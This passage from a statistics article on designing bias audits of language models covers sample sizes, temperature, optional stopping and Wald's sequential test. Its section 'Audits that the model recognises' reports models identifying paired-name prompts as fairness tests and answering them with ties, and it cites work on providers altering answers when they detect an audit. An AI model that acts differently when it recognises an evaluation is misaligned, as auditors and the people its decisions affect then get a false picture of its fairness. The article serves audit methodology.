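Many auditors set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0. The model should then always choose the most probable word. This may reduce noise, but it also changes what the audit measures. Suppose the model in the running example has a 52% probability of picking A in every prompt. At temperature 0 it would pick A every time, and a bias of 2 percentage points would appear as a bias of 50. If customers use the model at its normal temperature, the auditor should too.

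Temperature 0 does not necessarily reduce the number of prompts needed either. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions where the model's probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, each probability is rounded to 0 or 1, and the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. This removes the randomness within each question, but repeating the questions could have averaged that out. The error caused by variance between questions can only be reduced by asking more of them.

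If temperature 0 worked perfectly, every repetition would return the same answer, ρ would be 1, and repeated queries would add no information. In practice some variation remains. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes requests in batches, whose size can affect how it rounds numbers. A request's result may therefore depend on which other customers' requests arrive at the same moment. Some models do not offer the setting. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports an error message stating that the model accepts only the default value of 1. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. An auditor should therefore send some prompts twice to check whether the answers are fixed.

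### An audit of hiring, lending and medical triage

One of the largest recent audits of language models, which illustrates most of these design choices, tested a claim in *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) that the format of the question can reverse the direction of bias. Lukk gave 14 models 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, under names that signalled race and gender. When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants got 0.09 points more than White claimants (95% interval 0.05 to 0.14). When the models ranked several appeals side by side, Asian claimants ranked 0.067 positions lower than White claimants (0.017 to 0.116), while Black claimants did about as well as White ones. If question format had this effect generally, it could explain why published audits of the same models contradict each other.

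Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to two models with open weights (Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5) and three without (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The main study used 29,970 requests, a rerun of Lukk's own appeals used 2,500, and later extensions used 8,256. In each domain, they presented each of 12 applications under the same 40 names. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four with ties allowed. In the rankings that produced the main estimates, the candidates also differed in quality, so that no single request looked like a test of bias. Each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position.

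The reversal did not appear. The primary test compared the treatment of Black candidates in hiring between the two formats and found a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17, which is too wide to exclude a reversal of the size Lukk reported. None of the 36 planned contrasts (four demographic comparisons in each of the three domains and three formats) remained significant after correction. The table gives the main estimates for Black compared with White candidates and the smallest effect each part of the study could detect with a power of 0.80.

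| Outcome | Estimate (95% interval) | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, rating points | +0.047 (+0.002 to +0.092) | 0.064 |
| Lending, rating points | +0.045 (+0.016 to +0.074) | 0.042 |
| Triage, rating points | +0.003 (−0.015 to +0.021) | 0.026 |
| Hiring, yes-or-no decisions, percentage points | −0.2 (−0.5 to +0.2) | 0.47 |
| Hiring, rank positions, original sample | +0.03 (−0.15 to +0.20) | 0.251 |
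| Hiring, rank positions, with extension | +0.008 (−0.044 to +0.060) | 0.074 |

The ratings may be biased. Black candidates had a small advantage in hiring and lending, and the lending result has a p-value of roughly 0.003, which would be convincing if it were the only comparison. Correcting for 36 comparisons normally requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0014. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that a reader could see a small, consistent advantage here, about half the size of Lukk's in hiring.

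Pairing made the estimate from the yes-or-no hiring decisions much more precise. With 600 decisions for Black-sounding names and 600 for White-sounding ones, two independent groups would have given a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. The paired standard error was 0.17 points, because changing the name on an application almost never changed the decision. A gap of 0.2 points corresponds to about one decision in 600. This precision applies to the 12 applications in the study. A very strong or very weak candidate will get the same answer under any name, so an audit with few borderline cases may find little disagreement even if the model would discriminate between borderline candidates.

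The rankings were much less precise. The original hiring sample could detect differences no smaller than 0.251 positions, nearly four times the 0.067 that Lukk had reported. After seeing this estimate, Vohra and Ravikiran commissioned 600 more sets of four candidates and sent each set to all five models, which produced 3,000 requests and 12,000 ranking slots. The analysis treats the set as the independent unit, so the sample grew from 150 units to 750. Under the same analysis, the interval shrank from ±0.112 to ±0.052 positions, close to the factor of √5 that the inverse-square law predicts.

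With the extra data, the researchers could rule out a hiring penalty larger than 0.052 positions, which is below the margin of 0.067 they had set. However, they decided to collect more data after looking at the result, and the usual error rates assume a sample size chosen in advance. They disclosed this decision and kept the extension separate from the planned contrasts. The estimate also concerns Black candidates, while Lukk's penalty of 0.067 positions fell on Asian claimants. The smallest differences the rankings could detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so the study could have missed a penalty of Lukk's size in either setting.

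A null result is more credible if the same audit can detect a known bias. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated the planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 and the one of 0.25 at 0.19, and both intervals excluded zero. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, with intervals that included zero. These controls show that the analysis can detect large effects, but they provide little evidence that it can detect effects as small as those in dispute.

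Rerunning Lukk's appeals on the five models gave a penalty of 0.064 positions for Asian claimants and an advantage of 0.193 rating points for Black claimants. Both effects are in the same direction as the originals, but both intervals include zero. Vohra and Ravikiran conjecture that something about the charity appeals produces the reversal. Another possible explanation is that they allowed ties, since forcing a model to rank equal candidates may reveal a preference that would not show up otherwise.

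The order of the candidates had an estimated effect at least as large as that of their race or gender. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, although the data are not enough to establish which effect is larger. If an audit always listed White candidates first, they would gain more from being listed first than Asian claimants lost in Lukk's rankings.

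An error in one of the extensions shows why the pairs must match. Vohra and Ravikiran rephrased the instruction for a subset of the hiring applications to test whether its wording mattered. In one version, Black candidates appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White ones, but the schedule had accidentally put the Black-sounding names on weaker applications. Those applications averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the ones with White-sounding names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the wording fell to −0.01.

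### Audits that the model recognises

The most efficient pair, two requests identical except for a name, is also the easiest to recognise as a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models requests they had answered earlier and asked what the purpose had been. When the candidates in a ranking differed only in name, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list every time, and described it that way in their own words 89% of the time. They also gave all four candidates the same rank in every such request. When the candidates differed in quality, only 2% of the models' own descriptions mentioned a test of bias. The models chose that answer from the list for 70% of these rankings, but they also chose it for 74% of rankings with no demographic contrast, so offering the answer seems to have prompted it.

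Lukk found a similar pattern when models divided $10,000 among claimants. When the appeals differed only in names, the median model split the money equally every time. When the appeals also described different situations, the median model split it equally in 2% of the cases that varied race, and the average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121. The models may have detected a test, or they may have split the money equally because identical appeals warrant identical treatment. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, which fits the second explanation. Either way, the ties do not show how a model chooses between candidates who differ in other ways, as real applicants do. An auditor can make the test less obvious by varying the candidates' quality, but this brings back some of the variation that pairing removed and increases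 the number of queries needed.

The company that runs the system may also recognise the audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, note that regulators usually declare their audits or make them easy to detect, and that changing a few answers can be enough to change the verdict. No sample size or stopping rule can correct for answers prepared for the auditor, because more queries would only measure those answers more precisely.

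## What happens to false positives when the auditor checks the results along the way?

The sample size formulas assume the auditor analyzes the results once, after a fixed number of queries, but auditors often check earlier or continue for longer than planned, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with the hiring rankings. This flexibility is useful because, as Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, an unfair system harms people while the audit runs, and samples can be expensive to collect and label.

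Deciding when to stop by looking at the results is called optional stopping. With an ordinary significance test, it can raise the false positive rate to several times the stated 5%.

### Why a second look adds false positives

Suppose the model in the running example is neutral. The auditor plans 3,862 queries but also checks the results halfway, after 1,931. Each time, the auditor applies the ordinary one-sided 5% test and reports bias if the model has picked A at least 1,003 times by the first check or 1,983 times by the second.

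The test statistic, Z, is the number of picks for A in excess of half, divided by its standard error. After n queries with x picks for A:

Z = (x − n/2) / (√n/2)

If the model is neutral, Z fluctuates around zero as the answers come in, and at any single look it is above 1.645 in about 5% of audits. Of the audits above 1.645 at the halfway look, only about two fifths are still above it at the end. So about 2% of audits are above it at both looks, 3% only at the first, and another 3% only at the second, which gives a false positive rate of about 8%.

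If the auditor had continued the 3% of audits that cross the line only at the first look, later answers would have diluted the early run of luck, and the auditor would have cleared the model. An early run of picks for B does not end the audit, so the auditor makes more queries and the count has another chance to cross the line. Stopping at the first crossing therefore keeps the chance results that suggest bias and gives the other audits more time to produce one. The estimated bias also tends to be exaggerated, because the audit stops when the count is unusually lopsided.

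### The false positive rate by number of looks

In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much repeated testing increases the false positive rate. They asked, among other things, whether the rate becomes noticeably high before a very large number of tests. The classic figures in Pocock (1978), *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, show that it does. These figures are for a two-sided test at the 5% level, repeated at equal intervals on all the data collected so far.

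| Number of looks | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of looks, up to 1,000, adds 14 to 18 percentage points to the false positive rate. The rate is slightly lower for the one-sided test in the running example, at about 17% for ten looks.

In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) simulated a survey that resembles the running example. Respondents were equally likely to pick either of two political candidates. Checking an ordinary p-value after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500, produced a false positive in about 35% of simulated surveys. The same problem affects AI leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a set of test questions. Khosravi and Huo (2026) note in *Rank Confidence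 Sequences* that people tend to cut an evaluation short when the ranking seems clear and extend it when two models seem close. They simulated six equally accurate models and checked the results 200 times. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false statement about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs.

Waiting longer before the first look lowers the false positive rate, because small samples fluctuate most. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated researchers who compared two groups, tested after every additional observation per group, and gave up at 50. The false positive rate was 22% if they started testing at 10 observations per group and 16% if they started at 20.

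### Why unlimited looking ends in a false positive

An auditor who keeps testing a neutral model at the 5% level, with no limit on the number of queries, is certain to report bias eventually. The value of Z after 100,000 queries has a correlation of only 0.1 with its value after 1,000, because 99% of the data are new. Each hundredfold increase in the data therefore gives the auditor an almost independent 5% chance of a false positive, and without a limit there are infinitely many such chances.

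The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far Z wanders. It concerns the curve

√(2 ln ln n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With probability 1, Z rises above any curve a fixed percentage lower than this one infinitely often, but above any curve a fixed percentage higher only a finite number of times. Because the curve grows without limit, it eventually passes every fixed threshold, and Z must then cross that threshold too. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes a researcher who stops at the first p-value below the threshold as "predestined" to make this error.

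How much this matters in practice depends on the threshold. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who considered the objection theoretical because the curve grows so slowly that a cheat who wanted to stop at three standard errors might need to sample for billions of years.

This is reassuring for physicists, who use thresholds of three and five standard errors, but not for an auditor who tests at the 5% level. The curve reaches 1.96, the two-sided 5% threshold, at about 900 observations, but it does not reach 3 until about 10³⁹. When Molitor and colleagues extended their simulation to 100 million respondents and checked the results 1,479 times along the way, ordinary tests produced a false positive more than 90% of the time.

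### Testing after every batch and adding queries

The most obvious form of optional stopping in an audit is to test after every batch. An auditor who sends 386 queries a day and runs the ordinary test every evening for ten days has a 17% chance of wrongly concluding that a neutral model is biased. A sequential test avoids this by setting stricter thresholds that keep the combined false positive rate across all the tests at 5%.

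A less obvious form is adding queries because the result is nearly significant. Suppose 1,000 queries yield 520 picks for A and a p-value of 0.11, so the auditor sends another 500. The auditor would not have sent them if the first result had been significant. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data based on interim results. In their simulations, testing at 20 observations per group and adding 10 more if the result was not significant raised the false positive rate from 5% to 7.7%.

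How much the false positive rate rises depends on the rule for adding data. Reinagel (2023), in *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?*, simulated experiments that began with 8 observations per group and added 4 at a time. If researchers continued until they got a significant result or reached 1,000 per group, 43% of experiments without a real effect gave a false positive. If they added data only when the p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10, and stopped at 32 per group, the rate was 6.25%. When there is no effect, only 5% of experiments start with a p-value in that range, and fewer than half of those become significant, because new data tend to move the estimate towards zero.

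Very small additions to the sample raise the false positive rate even less. According to *One optional observation inflates α by 100/√n per cent* (2007), the option of adding one observation to a sample of 100 raises a 5% rate to only about 5.4% in the simplest cases.

Reinagel's restricted rule also detected real effects slightly more often than a fixed sample with the same false positive rate and a slightly larger average size. So adding queries can be sound if the auditor writes down the rule beforehand and lowers the significance threshold to allow for it. Without such a rule, nobody can say what the auditor would have done after a different result. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) notes that the overall error rate of this kind of exploratory procedure cannot be calculated if the number of tests is not specified in advance.

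### Restarting the audit or changing the metric

An auditor who finds no bias with the first set of prompts might write a new set and start again from zero. Each attempt uses fresh data and has its own 5% chance of a false positive, so the overall false positive rate rises faster than it does with repeated looks at accumulating data. It is 10% for two attempts, 23% for five and 40% for ten. Applying a sequential test to each attempt separately does not help, because every restart adds another 5% chance of a false positive. The auditor has to count the abandoned attempts too, for example by allowing each of five planned attempts a false positive rate of 1%.

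Simmons and colleagues list another source of false positives, which is the freedom to decide afterwards whether early data were part of a pilot. The risk remains even if the auditor has a good reason to restart, such as an ambiguous prompt, and sincerely regards the first attempt as a pilot. The auditor should therefore decide which queries belong to the pilot before seeing any answers.

An auditor can also choose what to measure after seeing the data. An audit of a hiring system might compare acceptance rates, average ratings or error rates by race, gender or age, and report whichever comparison shows a gap. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes switching metrics from switching attributes under a single fairness metric, and describes switching attributes as a form of the multiple comparisons problem.

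Simmons and colleagues measured the effect of similar choices in psychology. Researchers who could report either of two correlated measures, or their average, got a false positive 9.5% of the time. The rate rose to 14.4% if they could also add 10 observations per group, and to 60.7% if they could leave out an experimental condition and adjust for gender as well.

A sequential test controls the error from checking one comparison repeatedly, but not the error from choosing among several comparisons. Adapting the test to the data in hindsight also raises the false positive rate. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) demonstrates this by simulating up to 500 tosses of a fair coin. The test rejected fairness as soon as the data were 20 times as probable under a rival hypothesis as under a fair coin. It wrongly did so in 4.2% of runs when the rival hypothesis was fixed in advance, and in 22.5% when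 it was fitted to the data already observed.

### When the audited company can end the audit

The same chance fluctuations can help a company whose model is biased. Suppose the model picks A 52% of the time, and the company sees the count after every 386 queries, up to ten times, and can withdraw access whenever it likes. In about 30% of audits, at least one of those counts will show that the model has picked A no more than half the time. The company can end the audit at that point and announce that the data show no favouritism. If every audit ran to the end, fewer than 1% would have a final count with A picked no more than half the time.

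The company can avoid an adverse finding without such a clean count. A test after the first 386 queries would miss the bias in about 80% of audits, compared with 20% after all 3,862. A company that asks to stop early because nothing has turned up is therefore asking for a much weaker audit, even if it asks in good faith.

Sequential tests limit false accusations, so they offer no protection against a company ending the audit before it reaches a verdict. If that happens, the auditor should report the result as inconclusive and state how many queries were left. The terms of access can also guarantee a minimum number of queries and keep the running count hidden from the company. Pocock recommended some secrecy about interim results in cancer trials, because seeing interesting but non-significant differences can change how investigators behave.

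A company can get much the same effect by publishing only the audits it likes. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), employers have complete discretion to decide whether New York City's audit law covers them. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. This does not prove that any employer hid a bad result, since many may not use automated hiring tools. But readers of the 18 reports cannot know how many other audits took place or why nobody published them.

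### Dividing alpha equally among the looks

The simplest way to correct for repeated looks is the Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha by the number of looks. With ten planned looks, the auditor tests at 0.5% each time instead of 5%. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, no matter how the events are related, so the overall false positive rate cannot exceed 10 × 0.5%, or 5%.

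Testing at 0.5% at each of ten looks is stricter than necessary, because an auditor normally analyses all the data collected so far. By the tenth look, 90% of the data were already available at the ninth, and the correlation between the two test statistics is 0.95. A neutral model that crosses the threshold at one look is therefore likely to cross it at the next, and adding up the ten error rates counts the same false positive twice. The true false positive rate is only about half of the permitted 5%. If each look used only new data, the ten tests would be independent and their combined false positive rate would be 4.9%.

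Pocock calculated the significance level that keeps the overall false positive rate at 5% when used at every look. The last column below applies the sample size formula to the final look, with a two-sided test and a power of 0.80, to show how many more queries the equal division requires than Pocock's level.

| Planned looks | Level per look, alpha divided equally | Level per look, Pocock | Extra queries due to equal division |
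|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% | 2.94% | 4% |
| 5 | 1% | 1.58% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.06% | 15% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.75% | 21% |

Either correction can change whether a result counts as significant. Pocock's example is a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, in which the tumour response was analysed five times. The p-values were roughly 0.20, 0.34, 0.84, 0.07 and 0.04. The last would have been significant in a trial with a single analysis, but it is above the corrected threshold of 0.0158, so Pocock called the difference "interesting but inconclusive".

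Pocock's levels require the auditor to decide the number of looks in advance. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* says McPherson also wanted trial protocols to specify the number and timing of looks. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* argues that researchers can adjust alpha without planning the number of tests. This is possible if the sum of the levels is limited. For example, an auditor can test at 2.5% on the first look and halve the level on each later look. The sum never exceeds 5%, but the levels soon become too strict to be useful.

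In the running example, dividing alpha among ten looks raises the share of picks for A needed to detect bias at the final look from 51.3% to 52.1%. The biased model reaches this threshold in only 46% of audits, down from 80%, and the chance of detecting the bias at an earlier look offsets only part of that loss. If the auditor looks after every one of the 3,862 queries and divides alpha among all the looks, the final threshold rises to 53.4%, and the biased model reaches it in about 4% of audits.

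## How does Wald's sequential test reduce the number of queries?

An auditor who checks the results after every query and divides alpha equally among the checks will almost never detect a bias of 2 percentage points. Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) also allows a check after every query, but it keeps a power of 0.80 and usually needs far fewer queries than the fixed design. Wald developed the test for wartime quality control and published it in *Sequential tests of statistical hypotheses* (1945). According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, an important precursor was Dodge and Romig's 1929 work on inspections that took a second sample only if the first was equivocal.

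### The running total

The test compares two specific hypotheses, which in the running example are that the model picks A 50% of the time and that it picks A 52% of the time. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the answers so far under the second hypothesis divided by their probability under the first. Each pick of A multiplies it by 0.52/0.50, or 1.04, and each pick of B multiplies it by 0.48/0.50, or 0.96. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the auditor only has to keep a running total. With α for the false positive rate (0.05) and β for the probability of missing the bias (0.20), the procedure is:

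1. Start with a total of 0.
2. Send a query. Add ln 1.04 = 0.0392 if the model picks A, or ln 0.96 = −0.0408 if it picks B.
3. If the total is at least ln((1 − β)/α) = ln 16 = 2.77, stop and report bias.
4. If the total is at most ln(β/(1 − α)) = −1.56, stop and report no bias.
5. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Suppose the first five picks are A, A, B, A and B. The total goes from 0.039 to 0.078, 0.038, 0.077 and 0.036, so the audit continues. The audit needs at least 71 picks of A in a row or 39 picks of B in a row to reach a verdict. If it is still running after 1,000 queries and the model has picked A 520 times, the total is 0.80. The answers are then 2.2 times as probable from the biased model as from the neutral one, far short of the required 16.

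The auditor can also use the plain count of picks for A, reporting bias once it exceeds 51% of the queries by about 35 picks and no bias once it falls about 19 picks below 51%. After 1,000 queries, the thresholds are 545 picks or more for bias and 490 or fewer for no bias. After 3,000 queries, they are 1,565 and 1,510. The gap between the thresholds stays at about 54 picks, but it shrinks from 5.4% to 1.8% of the queries.

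### Why the boundaries give the stated error rates

Every sequence of answers that ends at the upper boundary is at least 16 times as probable from the biased model as from the neutral one, so an audit of the biased model is at least 16 times as likely to end there. Similarly, an audit of the biased model is at most 0.21 times as likely as an audit of the neutral one to end at the lower boundary. If the total always landed exactly on a boundary, both statements would be equalities, and the only error rates that satisfy them are 5% and 20%.

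The last answer usually carries the total slightly past the boundary, which statisticians call overshoot. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's boundaries therefore don't guarantee a false positive rate of at most α or a miss rate of at most β. They guarantee only that the false positive rate is at most α/(1 − β), the miss rate is at most β/(1 − α), and their sum is at most α + β. For the running example, the first two limits are 6.25% and 21.1%.

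The overshoot in the running example is tiny because a single answer moves the total by at most 0.041. The real error rates are about 4.9% and 19.6%. Overshoot matters more if the auditor sends queries in batches. If the auditor checks the total only after every 100 queries, the error rates fall to roughly 4% and 16%, but the audit takes about 400 more queries on average when the bias is real.

An auditor who needs a strict guarantee can use ln(1/α) = 3.00 and ln β = −1.61 as the boundaries. In the running example, these boundaries require about 11% more queries on average if the model is biased and 6% more if it is neutral. Fischer and Ramdas avoid some of these extra queries by increasing the weight of each answer as far as the guarantee allows. In their simulations, this method needed fewer observations than Wald's boundaries and still kept both error rates below their limits.

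One audit of AI services has measured the false positive rate of the SPRT. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) tested whether a reseller secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. They set alpha at 5% and allowed up to 200 queries per audit. The test wrongly flagged 2.35% of honest services. Overshoot and the limit of 200 queries would both push the rate below 5%.

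### The expected number of queries

Wald's identity implies that the expected number of queries in an audit equals the expected total at the end divided by the average amount that one query adds.

If the model is biased, the audit ends near 2.77 in 80% of cases and near −1.56 in the other 20%, so the expected final total is 0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56 = 1.91. Each query adds on average:

0.52 × ln 1.04 + 0.48 × ln 0.96 = 0.00080

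This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one observation provides on average for the true hypothesis against the other. Dividing the expected final total by this average, using unrounded values, gives 2,382 queries. If the model is neutral, the expected final total is 0.05 × 2.77 − 0.95 × 1.56 = −1.34, and each query changes the total by −0.00080 on average, so the audit takes 1,676 queries on average. Overshoot adds about 30 queries to each figure.

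The fixed design takes 3,862 queries whether or not the model is biased, so the SPRT saves 38% of them on average if the model is biased and 57% if it is neutral. The saving is larger for a neutral model because the auditor tolerates more misses than false accusations, which puts the lower boundary closer to zero than the upper one. If each query is an agentic run costing $6, the average cost falls from $23,172 to about $14,300 for a biased model and $10,100 for a neutral one. For short queries at 1.6 cents each, the average saving is $24 or $35, which may not justify the extra complexity.

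An auditor who considers a missed bias as serious as a false accusation can set both error rates to 5%. The boundaries are then 2.94 and −2.94, and the test takes about 3,310 queries on average, whether the model is neutral or biased. A fixed design would need about 6,760.

In sequential testing, the expected number of queries still grows with the inverse square of the excess over an even split. Near an even split, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is about twice the square of the excess, so halving the excess from 2 points to 1 quadruples the expected number of queries to about 9,530. The fixed design needs 15,455 queries to detect the same 1-point excess.

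### What the optimality theorem covers

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer queries on average than the SPRT, whether the model is neutral or has exactly the assumed bias.

There must be a limit of this kind because the auditor derives the verdict from the model's answers, so the answers must provide at least as much evidence on average as the verdict does. With the stated error rates, a verdict of bias is 16 times as probable from the biased model as from an unbiased one, and a verdict of no bias is 0.21 times as probable. For a biased model, the verdict therefore provides 1.91 units of evidence on average. At 0.00080 units per query, collecting that much evidence takes at least 2,382 queries on average. The fixed design collects 3.09 units on average, more than its verdict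 needs, because it continues even after the result is clear.

*Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) compares the SPRT with this limit on data from the Hillstrom experiment, a trial of marketing emails. The test's average length was within 0.8% of the limit for the error rates it achieved. It was 2 to 14% above the limit for the error rates requested, because overshoot made the test stricter than necessary.

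The theorem assumes independent answers and applies only when the true rate is one of the two in the hypotheses. It concerns the average length of an audit and does not limit how long a single audit can run.

### True rates other than 50% and 52%

A real model may not match either hypothesis. The table shows how an audit designed to distinguish 50% from 52% performs when the true rate is something else. The figures are approximate and ignore overshoot.

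| True rate of picking A | Audits that report bias | Average number of queries | Audits longer than 3,862 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1,676 | 9% |
| 51% | 36% | 2,700 | 23% |
| 52% | 80% | 2,382 | 16% |
| 53% | 96% | 1,610 | 3% |
| 55% | over 99% | 860 | under 0.1% |

When a model picks A 51% of the time, the effects of its A and B picks on the total cancel out on average, so the total moves randomly until it reaches one of the boundaries. The lower boundary is closer, so the audit reports bias only 36% of the time. The fixed design does no better, at about 34%. The model is biased, but by choosing 52% as the alternative, the auditor has accepted that smaller biases will often go undetected.

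When the bias is larger than assumed, the SPRT stops early, while the fixed design still sends all 3,862 queries. This may help to explain why the SPRT saved more runs than expected in *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which used it to check whether an AI agent had become less reliable after a change, such as a new prompt. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs with a fixed design, so a suite of 50 tests would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. Theory suggested that the SPRT would save about half of the runs, but it saved 78% in his experiments. Agents that succeed more often than the hypotheses assume would produce a larger saving. For example, if the test compares success rates of 90% and 80% with error rates of 5% and 10%, an agent that never fails passes after 20 runs.

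A sequential test saves fewer queries when the candidates are close. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient ways to evaluate language models, notes that a sequential method may need almost the full set of test questions to separate two similar models.

Assuming too large a bias is more serious. Suppose the auditor tests 50% against 55%, but the true rate is 52%. The total drifts towards the upper boundary only if the true rate is above 52.5%, so here it drifts towards the lower one even though the model is biased. The audit ends after about 400 queries on average and reports bias in only 26% of cases. Assuming too small a bias instead makes the audit longer. A test of 50% against 51% detects the bias in the 52% model about 99% of the time but takes about 4,550 queries on average. The auditor should therefore choose the smallest bias that matters, as in a fixed design,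 and let the test stop early if the true bias is larger.

### Long runs and the query budget

The length of a single audit varies widely. In the running example, one audit in a hundred takes more than 8,000 queries if the model is biased, and more than 11,000 if the true rate is 51%. The SPRT has no maximum length, so an audit can exceed the auditor's budget.

Truncation means stopping the test at a set number of queries. Its effect on the error rates depends on what the auditor does with the unfinished audits. In the table, the limit is 3,862 queries.

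| What the auditor does when the budget runs out | False positive rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an inconclusive result | 4% | 0.66 |
| Reports bias if the total is above zero | 9% | 0.79 |
| Reports bias if the model has picked A at least 1,988 times | 5% | 0.72 |

A total above zero means the data favour the biased hypothesis, but about half of the unfinished audits of neutral models also end above zero. Counting those audits as biased nearly doubles the false positive rate. The stricter threshold of 1,988 uses only the part of the 5% false positive allowance that the earlier looks did not use.

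Truncating the test at 3,862 queries with this threshold therefore lowers its power by 8 percentage points compared with the fixed design, but the average number of queries falls to roughly 2,150 for a biased model and 1,550 for a neutral one. An auditor who can run up to 5,800 queries, one and a half times the fixed design, gets a power of about 0.78 and still uses only about 2,300 queries on average when the model is biased.

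The auditor has to choose the budget and the final rule before the first query. Fischer and Ramdas note that a fixed maximum number of queries also lets the auditor calculate both error rates exactly in simple cases, and so adjust the boundaries instead of relying on Wald's approximation.

### Boundaries that move closer together

Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss addressed the long runs more directly in 1957 by looking for the test that keeps both error rates below their limits and has the smallest expected number of observations at the worst possible true rate. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) describes how such a test requires less confidence to stop as the sample grows. The test's boundaries start further apart than those of the SPRT and then converge, so the test must end. T. W. Anderson proposed a simpler design in 1960, with straight boundaries that converge and a fixed maximum number of observations.

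Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, calculated the best tests of this kind for yes-or-no data. The table shows their results for a test of 40% against 50% when the true rate is about 45%, close to the worst case. The "99%" columns give the length that only one audit in a hundred exceeds.

| Both error rates | Fixed design | SPRT, average | SPRT, 99% | Kiefer-Weiss, average | Kiefer-Weiss, 99% | Kiefer-Weiss, maximum |
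|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 268 | 213 | 835 | 189 | 409 | 744 |
| 1% | 535 | 519 | 2,037 | 396 | 726 | 1,082 |
| 0.1% | 944 | 1,173 | 4,605 | 726 | 1,177 | 1,558 |

With error rates of 0.1%, the SPRT takes more observations on average than the fixed design, and its longest audits take almost five times as many. Novikov and colleagues call the lengths of these audits "catastrophic". The hypotheses in the table are 10 points apart, so by the inverse-square law a 2-point difference requires about 25 times as many observations. With 5% error rates, one SPRT audit in a hundred would then take more than about 20,900 queries, compared with 10,200 for the Kiefer-Weiss test.

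The Kiefer-Weiss test keeps most of the saving when one of the hypotheses is true. A fixed design with similar error rates then takes 1.8 to 2.4 times as many observations. Novikov and colleagues also question how much the worst case matters, since at a rate halfway between the hypotheses the verdict is about as informative as a coin toss. An auditor with a large budget may therefore reasonably prefer the SPRT, but one who has to promise a completion date needs a test with a maximum number of queries.

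The worst case gets even worse if the answers do not follow the assumed pattern at all, for example because the model changes during the audit. Fauss, Poor and Zoubir (2026), in *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem*, looked for a test whose expected length stays below a limit no matter what process generates the data. If the data alone determine when to stop, the best such test is the fixed design. The only way to improve on it is to stop partly at random, ending some audits early so that others can run longer.

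### Unknown base rates and related answers

The forced choice suits the SPRT because the auditor knows how often a neutral model picks A. In an audit of hiring or lending, the auditor doesn't know the base rate. Statisticians call it a nuisance parameter because the auditor needs it to calculate the likelihood ratio but isn't otherwise interested in it.

An auditor who guesses the acceptance rate wrong can falsely accuse a system of bias. Suppose the auditor assumes that an unbiased system accepts 50% of both groups, and that a biased one accepts 50% of the first group and 52% of the second. Both hypotheses assume the same rate for the first group, so the system's answers for that group don't affect the total. If the system actually accepts 52% of both groups, it treats them equally, but the test will report bias 80% of the time.

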